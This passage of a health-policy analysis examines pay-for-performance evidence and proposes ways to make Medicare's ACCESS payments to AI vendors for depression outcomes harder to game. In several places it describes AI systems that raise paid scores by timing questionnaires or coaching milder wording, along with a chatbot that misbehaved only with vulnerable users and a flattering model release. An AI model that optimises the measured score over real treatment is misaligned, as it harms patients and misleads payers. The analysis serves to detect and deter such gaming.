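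The main reply is that deaths began rising too early for the programme to have caused the rise. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already increasing before the programme, and that the rate of increase did not change when the government announced the programme or when the penalties began. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*, which used data from before the programme, had found a small rise in heart failure deaths, of 0.2 percentage points over three years.

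Some deaths may also have moved from the in-hospital count to the post-discharge count. Deaths in hospital were falling over the same years. If hospitals sent more dying patients home or to a hospice, deaths after discharge would rise without anyone dying sooner. Wadhera and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because they found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, the window they used as an alternative to 30 days from discharge.

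The evidence makes a large increase in deaths unlikely but can't exclude a small one. The penalties applied to most American hospitals at once, so there was no good comparison group. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) also found more deaths among white patients with heart failure, though the trend for Black patients was no worse. Researchers could at least investigate the question, because Medicare records deaths separately from readmissions.

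### Payments that seem to have worked

Washington State had better results with depression. In its programme, community clinics provide collaborative care, with a care manager who follows each patient. From the second year, part of the clinics' funding depended on providing care such as prompt follow-up and a psychiatrist's review of patients who weren't improving.

Bao and colleagues (2017) studied 1,806 patients in this programme. The payment rule raised the rates of three recommended kinds of care by 9% to 30%. Under the rule, patients were also about 45% more likely at any given time to reach a clinically significant improvement in depression, with a plausible range from 4% to 103%. The clinics earned nothing extra for lower symptom scores, so they had no direct financial reason to influence the scores.

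This is encouraging, but more frequent follow-up also means more frequent questionnaires, so clinics may record a patient's first good score sooner even if the patient recovers no faster. The clinics also had another year of experience by the time the payments began.

The Alternative Quality Contract, which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts began in 2009, combined quality payments with a limit on spending. The insurer gave groups of doctors a budget for all of their patients' care. The groups shared in savings and usually in losses, and could earn bonuses of up to 10% for their results on 64 quality measures. Song and colleagues (2019) estimated that over eight years, spending on claims for the first groups to join was about 12% lower than if it had grown as it did in comparison states. Most quality measures improved more than they did in the rest of New England or the country.

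In the first few years, the insurer paid out more in bonuses and shared savings than it saved on claims. The groups also chose to join, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the bonuses rather than the budget. Combining the two probably discouraged groups from gaming either one. A group that skimped on care to save money risked its quality bonus, and one that ordered needless tests to improve its quality results had to pay for them from its budget.

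Randomized trials are less encouraging. Petersen and colleagues (2013) paid individual doctors at American veterans' clinics for controlling patients' blood pressure or responding properly when it was high. The share of patients who met this standard rose by about 8 percentage points more for these doctors than for doctors who weren't offered the payments, but the advantage disappeared after the payments ended.

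*History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a trial that offered doctors up to $1,024 for each patient who met cholesterol targets. Asch and colleagues (2015) found that harmful cholesterol fell by 28 mg/dL when doctors could earn the money and by 25 mg/dL when nobody could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fell by 34 mg/dL when doctors and patients shared the payment, which was a real improvement over the unpaid group. If the trial had only compared patients with their own starting levels, the paid doctors would have seemed very successful.

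Recent reviews reached similar conclusions. *General practice incentives* (Harris, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 earlier reviews of payment in primary care. It found small improvements, mainly in the activities that earned money and in the weaker studies. There was too little evidence to judge the effect on outcomes such as deaths. *From Volume to Value*, another systematic review, also found stronger evidence that care improved than that clinical outcomes did.

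### How much of the improvement was false

There are only a few estimates of how large the false gains in these programmes were. Coding accounts for about half of the apparent fall in American readmissions. In Scotland, changes in recording may explain half to three-quarters of the fall in blood pressure control among diabetic patients. Neither figure is a typical rate of gaming, because hospitals did not plan all of the coding change and the Scottish estimate depends on an assumption about two kinds of care.

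The proportions are high partly because the real improvements were small. If payment raises true performance by 2 points and better record-keeping adds another 2, half of the measured gain is false even though there was little gaming. The absolute numbers matter more to a patient, and in Britain neither the benefits nor the harms appear to have been large.

There is almost no evidence on the kind of payment that ACCESS makes for depression. None of these studies examined a large payment tied to patients' ratings of their own mood and also checked those ratings with independent interviews. The evidence from England's therapy service came closest, but it lacked a comparison group. Most of the British studies stop after three years, and none of the programmes paid for care delivered by software.

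### Reasons to expect a larger effect with AI

A vendor may depend much more on the payment measure than a doctor or hospital does. British practices had 20% to 25% of their income at stake under the scheme, and American hospitals risk at most 3% of their basic inpatient payments. Under ACCESS, a vendor can lose half its payment, which is half the income of a start-up with no other customers. But the evidence that higher stakes cause more distortion is thin. Dutch job-placement companies selected easier clients when all their pay depended on results, but British doctors seldom seem to have abused their right to exclude patients, even though their scheme offered unusually large rewards.

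The ability to run experiments is a stronger reason for concern, because it favours changing the score over changing the treatment. Suppose a vendor gives a new treatment to a random half of its 1,000 patients. If changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the vendor can reliably detect a benefit of about 0.9 points, but only after waiting months for the results.

Now suppose the AI tests whether to ask the questions before or after a conversation, choosing at random each time, and each patient answers ten times. With 10,000 scores that vary by about 3 points around each patient's average, it can detect an effect of about 0.2 points. A doctor with thirty depressed patients could detect neither effect.

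Chai's and Sword's experiments show that this kind of tuning can raise other measures, but no published study shows a vendor using it to raise a health plan's payment measure.

Doctors also have professional habits and a licence to lose. Those habits probably help to explain why British doctors rarely abused exclusions, but a licence is an imperfect safeguard. In a survey taken after report cards appeared, most of the heart surgeons who responded admitted to choosing healthier patients. An AI model's training gives it something like habits, but further training can override them, as it did in Williams and colleagues' safety-trained chatbot. ACCESS requires a licensed medical director, but one physician can't read every conversation.

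### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Software can log every message, reading and questionnaire, a record that neither the British scheme nor the readmissions programme had. An investigator could check these logs to see whether a vendor asked for scores at unusual times. But logs help only if someone keeps them and the payer can see them, which has not always been true of therapy scores or AI scribes' recordings.

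Software may also behave more uniformly than thousands of separate doctors, but testing one version may still not reveal how it treats everyone. Williams and colleagues' results are direct evidence of this, because their chatbot behaved badly only with the small group of users it could identify as vulnerable. Uniformity could also spread harm more widely. A trick used by one British practice affected a few thousand patients, whereas a flaw in a popular app could affect all of its users in the same week.

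Testing before release has a mixed record. Sword's researchers used a benchmark that was not part of their counselling model's training, and it showed that the model was getting worse. OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though some testers had doubts. A payer that approves one version also needs to know when the vendor replaces it.

The best reason for optimism is that software may lower the cost of real treatment as well as the cost of improving scores without it. In the earlier model of a vendor's choice, halving both costs would double the treatment patients receive, while the same share of the measured gain would be false. Patients would be better off, although the payer would still pay for some improvement that never happened.

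Moodivate and Therabot support the first half of this argument, since in trials both reduced symptoms more than the comparison groups' care did. The British results suggest there may also be more to gain where care is poor. Ho and colleagues found that payment raised recorded performance most where it had been lowest (a correlation of −0.77 after one year), and most Americans with high blood pressure do not have it under control. But no trial has compared the same AI service with and without payment for its results.

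## Designing payment measures that are harder to game

In the earlier model of a vendor's choice, changing the price per point did not change how much of a measured gain was real. A payer therefore has to make it harder to raise scores without improving health, or stop paying for improvement that would have happened anyway. Both cost money, and ACCESS pays only $180 for a behavioural health patient's first year.

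### Paying for the difference from a comparison group

ACCESS pays for improvement that comes from natural recovery and regression to the mean. A randomized comparison group removes both from the result. It also removes most of the benefit of choosing easy patients, since the controls will be easy patients too. Risk adjustment can't do the same, because it accounts only for what the payer records.

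ACCESS already assigns about one applicant in ten to a control group, but that is too few to judge a single vendor. When success rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between n patients and m controls is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/m).

For 1,000 patients and 111 controls it is 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that.

| Comparison | Patients | Controls | Margin of error (points) |
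|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, one year | 1,000 | 111 | ±9.8 |
| One vendor, three years together | 3,000 | 333 | ±5.7 |
| One vendor, half of applicants refused | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4.4 |
| One vendor against every vendor's controls | 1,000 | 11,100 | ±3.2 |
| All vendors together | 100,000 | 11,100 | ±1.0 |

Most of the error comes from the small number of controls, so pooling controls across companies greatly reduces it. But pooling weakens the protection against patient selection. People who apply to a meditation company may be less ill than those who apply to a psychiatric clinic, and a shared control group would then make the meditation company look more effective than it is.

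Paying each vendor for the difference between its patients' success rate and its controls' would also make each false success more profitable. Suppose 50% of a vendor's 1,000 patients succeed, compared with 40% of its controls, so the service has added 100 successes. To keep the vendor's income at $144,000, Medicare would have to pay $1,440 for each added success, five times the present $288. A false success would also earn five times as much, and comparison with the control group would not reveal it, because nobody has a reason to distort the controls' scores. If Medicare paid for positive differences and ignored negative ones, a vendor with no effect would still collect about $29,000 a year on average by chance.

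Medicare would do better to use all the controls together to set the success rate at which payment for results begins. If 35% of controls met their targets, Medicare could pay half the fee unconditionally and let the other half rise from nothing at a 35% success rate to the full amount at 50%. Each success in that range would be worth $480. PHTI's workshop participants also wanted comparisons made "at the population level". But any rule that stops paying for natural recovery concentrates the same money on fewer successes, so it also needs better measurement.

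The main objection is that Medicare refuses a service to people who want it. Refusing is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the service works.

### Measuring the controls

Vendors don't submit symptom scores for controls. When an eligibility check shows that someone is a control, the vendor must display a message from CMS's *Beneficiary Notices*. The message begins "You are not eligible to enroll", explains the random assignment and gives a telephone number, but doesn't ask the person any questions. The document also suggests wording to warn applicants that CMS may get their records from health information exchanges, the networks through which clinics share data. Those records will include laboratory results for some controls, but PHQ-9 scores only for those whose clinic happened to give them the questionnaire.

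So Medicare would have to survey the controls. The best time for the first questionnaire is before the eligibility check, when neither the vendor nor the applicant knows the assignment. Then if the vendor inflated starting scores, the inflation would be equal in both groups and cancel out. But one applicant in ten would describe their depression to a company that then turned them away, and somebody would have to respond if that person reported suicidal thoughts.

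One outside surveyor should contact both groups in the same way to collect the data for the final score. Suppose half the people in each group have met their targets. The vendor pesters its patients until 90% answer, while only 60% of the controls answer a postal survey. If missing answers count as failures, the success rates are 45% and 30%, and a useless service appears to add 15 percentage points. Leaving out people who don't answer would remove the error in this example, but not if their results differ from those of people who do.

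Medicare could survey only its 11,100 controls and an equal number of randomly chosen patients. If everyone answered, this would measure the programme's effect to within about 1.3 points. At an assumed $20 per survey, surveying each person twice would cost about $890,000, or 6% of the $14.4 million that Medicare would pay for 100,000 behavioural patients.

### Taking measurement away from the vendor

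An ACCESS vendor measures its own results. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

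In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and required them to use randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the work, and an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

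Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often just within it. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

This is the best evidence that independent measurement can improve the outcome as well as the accuracy of reports, but it has limits as a guide for Medicare. The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much random assignment or central payment contributed. Plants also cut emissions partly because the regulator severely punished the worst polluters. And an agency can retest a chimney, whereas depression has to be measured by asking the patient. Pollution also varies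 from week to week, though, and repeated readings still revealed the average bias in the reports.

Medicare could appoint an outside organization to collect the final PHQ-9 on a date that the vendor doesn't choose. CMS already plans to offer vendors in the chronic pain track an optional CMS-hosted application that gives patients one set of pain and function questionnaires. A similar but compulsory application for depression could send the answers straight to Medicare. With a single fixed reading, the unchanged patient in the earlier example would have a 7% chance of being wrongly counted as a success, compared with 34% when the vendor can choose from six readings.

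Patients may be less willing to answer a message from Medicare than one from an app they use every day. Because missing scores count as failures, an honest vendor would lose money whenever a recovered patient didn't answer. Letting the vendor remind patients would raise the response rate, but the vendor would then know when scores were being collected and could be especially encouraging at that time.

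Physical tests prevent some gaming. In the tobacco track planned for 2027, a saliva test could check whether someone has smoked in the past few days by measuring cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. However, nicotine patches also produce a positive result.

### How large a penalty has to be

Random checks cost less than measuring everyone, but the penalty has to make up for the cases that nobody checks. If a false success earns g, the payer checks a share q of successes, and the vendor loses P when a check finds a false one, cheating is unprofitable only if

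P > g/q.

With $288 at stake and 5% of successes checked, the penalty must exceed $288/0.05 = $5,760 for a false success to lose the vendor money on average. If Medicare took back only the $288, the vendor would lose an average of $14.40 per false success and keep $273.60. If the check missed half of the false successes it examined, the penalty would have to exceed $11,520.

Honest vendors would also owe fines of this size, because patients relapse and questionnaires contain error. If a second interview wrongly contradicted 10% of real successes, a vendor with 500 real successes would have 25 of them checked and two or three contradicted. It would owe about $14,400 in fines, a tenth of its income.

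Medicare can get the same deterrent more fairly by extrapolating from the sample. At a 5% checking rate, each checked success stands for 20. If Medicare applies the sample's failure rate to all the vendor's successes, each false one it finds costs the vendor 20 × $288, again $5,760. But Medicare can first subtract the 10% contradiction rate it would expect from an honest vendor. A sample of 25 interviews is too small for this because its failure rate could easily be off by 12 percentage points, so smaller vendors would need a higher checking rate.

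Comparing average scores provides more information per interview. Two PHQ-9 readings from a patient whose condition hasn't changed typically differ by about 3 points because of measurement error. With 50 repeat readings, Medicare could estimate the average gap between the vendor's scores and the interviewer's to within about 0.8 points, so a gap of 2 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

Payers can also reward vendors for reporting bad news, as ACCESS does for some patients with high blood pressure. CMS lets a vendor enrol a patient who reports having been diagnosed, but some people have high readings only in a clinic. If home readings are normal, and the patient takes no blood pressure drugs and has no other qualifying condition, the patient has to leave ACCESS. A vendor that submits those readings can keep up to two months' payment, while one that hides them has to return everything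 it received for that patient. Medicare could also let a vendor keep part of the payment when it reports that a recovered patient has relapsed.

### Slopes, cliffs and smaller stakes

ACCESS sets a payment threshold for each patient. A four-point fall on the PHQ-9 earns nothing, and a fifth point can earn $288. Medicare could instead pay for the average fall across a vendor's patients. If an average fall of 5 points earned the full $144 per patient, each point would be worth $28.80, whether a patient went from 14 to 13 or from 24 to 23. The vendor would have no reason to neglect patients who were far from the target or had already reached it.

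A slope does little against tricks that work on every patient. A vendor that found a way to lower every score by one point would earn an extra $28,800 per 1,000 patients under the slope. If changes in scores have a standard deviation of 5 and average close to the target, about 8% of patients might be a point short of it, so under the cliff the same trick would add about 80 successes, worth $23,000. A slope would also overpay for patients with high starting scores, which tend to fall on their own, unless Medicare subtracted the average fall among controls who started at the same level.

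Putting less money at risk reduces the total reward for gaming, but the reward per success also depends on the range of success rates over which the money is spread. Suppose Medicare lowered the maximum cut for poor results from 50% to 20% and changed nothing else. Each success would still be worth $288 while the success rate was between 40% and 50%. To lower that value, Medicare would have to spread the smaller amount over a wider range. If the cut were 20%, or $28.80 per patient, at a success rate of zero and shrank evenly to nothing at 50%, each success would be worth $57.60. The penalty needed to deter gaming with 5% checking would drop to $1,152.

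The drawback is that a vendor that helped nobody would keep $115.20 per patient instead of $72. A weaker incentive also reduces the reward for treating patients by the same proportion as the reward for moving their scores by other means. It makes sense only if vendors have other reasons to treat people well, such as their reputation with doctors or the threat of expulsion.

### When a second measure induces real work

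*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when an evaluation rule can get people to do real work instead of gaming. In its model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees the resulting measures but not the effort. For example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. A teacher who grades only the test will get cheating. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of anything else is worth 3, so the student studies, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either score. (If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the teacher may need different weights.)

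To replace an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If studying added only 1 point to each score, replacing an hour of it would take 40 minutes in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an evaluator can induce an activity if, and only if, no mix of other activities produces scores at least as good for less effort. They also proved that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the activity, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

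Treating depression lowers a patient's PHQ-9 score and improves their daily functioning, while giving the PHQ-9 at a good moment lowers only the score. Adding a measure of daily functioning could therefore make treatment the easiest way to earn the payment. But if the vendor gives both questionnaires after the same pleasant conversation, that one trick improves both scores. In the student example, such a trick would earn 6 points an hour against 4 for studying, and no choice of weights would help. The second measure has to come from a source the trick doesn't affect, such as an outside interviewer. ACCESS pairs the PHQ-9 with the GAD-7, but the vendor gives both.

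The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity changes each measure. Payers don't know this, but they could learn some of it by having vendors randomize when they ask the questions.

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that keeping a measure secret is generally not a robust way to prevent gaming, because people can work out the rule from the decisions and insiders gain an advantage. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies a related model with pass-or-fail rules, in which people may not know the rule or how their own actions affect the result. A vendor in that position could be unable to game the measure, but it could also waste effort on the wrong things.

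A public lottery would work better. Medicare could publish four measures and have its surveyor give each patient the questionnaire for only one, drawn at random at the end. On average, the vendor would earn the same as if each measure carried a quarter of the weight, so it would have to do well on all four. The drawback is that results for small vendors would be noisier.

### Checks, relapses and patients who get worse

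Vendors already submit patients' own ratings of how much they have changed, and CMS could use these to decide which vendors to audit. If 80% of the patients counted as successes at most vendors say they feel better, but only 50% do at one vendor, interviewers should start with that vendor. The survey of daily functioning is less useful as a check while it is optional, because a vendor with poor results can leave it out. Medicare could require it for a random fifth of patients, which would spare the rest 12 questions. Tying much money to either measure would give vendors a reason to try to influence those answers too.

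The measure counts a depressed patient as a failure whether their score rises from 14 to 24 or falls from 14 to 10. Medicare could subtract one success for each patient whose score rises by 6 points or more. Measurement error alone would produce such a rise in about 2% of patients whose depression hasn't changed, so Medicare should subtract successes only for cases in excess of the rate among controls.

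Removing patients from the calculation because of suicidal thoughts needs a different rule from other removals, because a penalty would discourage vendors from reporting those thoughts. Medicare could count these removals without tying payment to them. If 1% of similar patients normally develop suicidal thoughts in a year, a vendor with 1,000 patients should expect about 10 removals. Twenty or more would happen by chance less than once in 200 years and should trigger an investigation.

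The early reporting rule lets a vendor get paid for an improvement that doesn't last. Medicare could instead use the average of the last two quarterly scores, which CMS already collects, though only for monitoring. Averaging two readings on fixed dates would cut an unchanged patient's chance of being counted as a success from 7% to about 2%, or 4% if half of the error is common to both readings. Vendors must now submit each new score 70 to 110 days after the previous one, and Medicare would have to narrow that 40-day window to limit their choice of date. But patients who recover early and stop answering would count as failures. As a compromise, Medicare could pay most of the money at the first success and the rest if the next scheduled score confirms it.

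Payers that copy the model should keep its rule that dropouts count as failures, even when the vendor ends a patient's enrolment after documented loss of contact.

### Rules for the software

A payer could require the vendor to separate treatment from measurement, so that the treating system has no access to the schedule or answers of the questionnaire that determines payment. Slingshot's pilot kept survey answers from its chatbot, so this is feasible.

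The clinical objection to having Medicare collect the scores instead of the vendor is that whoever treats a patient should know when the patient is getting worse, and the PHQ-9 asks about suicidal thoughts. The vendor could therefore keep collecting its own scores for treatment as often as it liked, while Medicare collected separate ones for payment. Medicare's surveyor would have to pass on any report of suicidal thoughts the same day.

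Separation would not stop a chatbot from teaching patients to describe the same mood in milder words, because they would carry that habit to any PHQ-9. To guard against this, the payer needs some data that the vendor can't tune its system on. Medicare could interview a random sample of patients and give the vendor one average result a year. Only the individual answers would stay private. The vendor could know the interview questions, which avoids Kleinberg and Raghavan's objection to secret rules, but it couldn't test forty product changes against one result a year. Similarly, a benchmark that was not used in training revealed the decline of Sword's counselling model.

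Vendors should also disclose what they train their models to maximize, which metrics they use to judge product experiments, and how they choose between models and prompts. If a payer learned that a vendor keeps whichever version gets the lowest PHQ-9 scores, it would know what to check. Companies will object that this reveals trade secrets, and a company that rents a language model may not know how the developer trained it. No study has tested whether such disclosure reduces gaming. Disclosure would also miss cases where the market favours products that happen to score well, since no company would have anything to disclose.

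If each submitted score carried the software's version number, Medicare could compare scores before and after an update. With 500 patients on each version and a standard deviation of 5 points, it could estimate a change in the average to within about 0.6 points. A sudden improvement might be real, so Medicare would then check whether results from the independent interviews had improved too. Reports of model changes should also cover changes to prompts, reminders and the timing of questionnaires, because these can move scores as much as a new model does.

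Little of this is required today. CMS asks applicants to describe their technology in up to 1,000 characters and to identify any regulated devices, but not to say what the software optimizes. Its participation rules require vendors to report material changes in ownership, licensure or exclusion status, but don't mention changes to a model. CMS could require both disclosures in the agreement each vendor signs.

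The FDA's TEMPO pilot comes closer, since CMS ties use of a pilot device to any plan its manufacturer has discussed with the FDA for limiting risks and reporting performance. But the pilot is optional, and the performance data could be the same vendor-collected scores that determine payment. For authorized devices, US law generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. Moving a questionnaire to a time of day that yields better scores would probably not require a new submission.

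The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to document what a system is designed to optimize. Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and the documents are for regulators, not payers.

### What the rules would cost

Some remedies cost almost nothing. Medicare wouldn't need to hire anyone to set a fixed date for the final score, average two quarterly scores, or ask for the starting score before the eligibility check. Other remedies could use up much of a $180 payment.

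Suppose outside questionnaires cost $10 per patient, interviews with 5% of patients cost $60 each, and disclosure and version reports cost each vendor $20,000 a year. Proving results would then cost $15 per patient for a vendor with 10,000 patients, $33 for one with 1,000, and $213 for one with 100, which is more than the smallest vendor would be paid for the care.

*VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (Barr, 2026) argues that CMS is putting more of providers' income at risk while many of them lack the systems to measure their own performance. PHTI notes that ACCESS's low rates already favour automated vendors. Extra paperwork would also favour large vendors.

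A new reporting duty could also drive out honest vendors. In the earlier model, a vendor that refused to move scores made a profit of 0.5, and one that moved them cheaply made 1.5. If the duty cost each vendor 0.6, the honest one would go out of business and the other would still make 0.9. A measure that made moving scores eight times as expensive would cut the second vendor's profit to 0.63 and leave the honest vendor's unchanged. Payers should judge each rule by how much harder it makes moving scores, and drop those that only produce reports.

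For the same reason, Medicare itself should pay for outside measurement, as the central fund did in Gujarat. At the assumed prices, the questionnaires and interviews would add $13 to the $144 Medicare pays per patient. In the earlier example of a useless service with 1,000 patients, fixing the date of the final reading would save Medicare about $26,000, twice the cost of the measurement. Fixing the date would save nothing with an honest vendor, so the spending pays for itself only if false successes are fairly common.

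Payers could also share the cost. CMS already plans to let other payers use its reporting system and, where the law allows, to pass vendors' results on to them. One outside surveyor could then serve every plan, and a vendor would have to report each software change only once.

| Weakness | Remedy | Main cost or objection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for natural recovery | Set the payment threshold from pooled randomized controls | Surveys of controls; some applicants refused; more money per success | Strong for measuring effects; untested as a payment rule for AI |
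| Vendor measures its own results | Outside measurement on a date the vendor doesn't choose | About $10 per patient (assumed); fewer replies | Strong in one field experiment on pollution |
| Little risk of detection | Random checks, with failures extrapolated to all successes | Interviews; large samples for small vendors | Simple arithmetic; random checks were part of the Gujarat package |
| Attention only to patients near a target | Payment for each point of improvement | Doesn't stop tricks that lower every score | Good evidence that cliffs distort; little on slopes |
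| High reward for each false success | Less money at risk, spread over a wider range | Weaker reward for treatment; more paid for failure | Theory, with mixed evidence from earlier programmes |
| One trick improves the only paid measure | A second measure from a different source | More questions; the payer must know what moves each measure | Mathematical proof under simple assumptions |
| Improvement that doesn't last | Average of two scheduled scores | Recovered patients who stop answering | Calculation from known measurement error |
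| Harm that the success rate misses | Deductions for worsening; a count of removals for suicidal thoughts | Chance cases; a penalty on removals would discourage reporting | Little direct evidence |
| Software tuned to the paid score | Separate systems and interview data the vendor never sees | Same-day safety alerts; interview costs | Indirect, from experiments on AI training |
| Unknown objectives and silent updates | Disclosure and version numbers | Trade secrets; fixed costs for small vendors | None on whether they reduce gaming |
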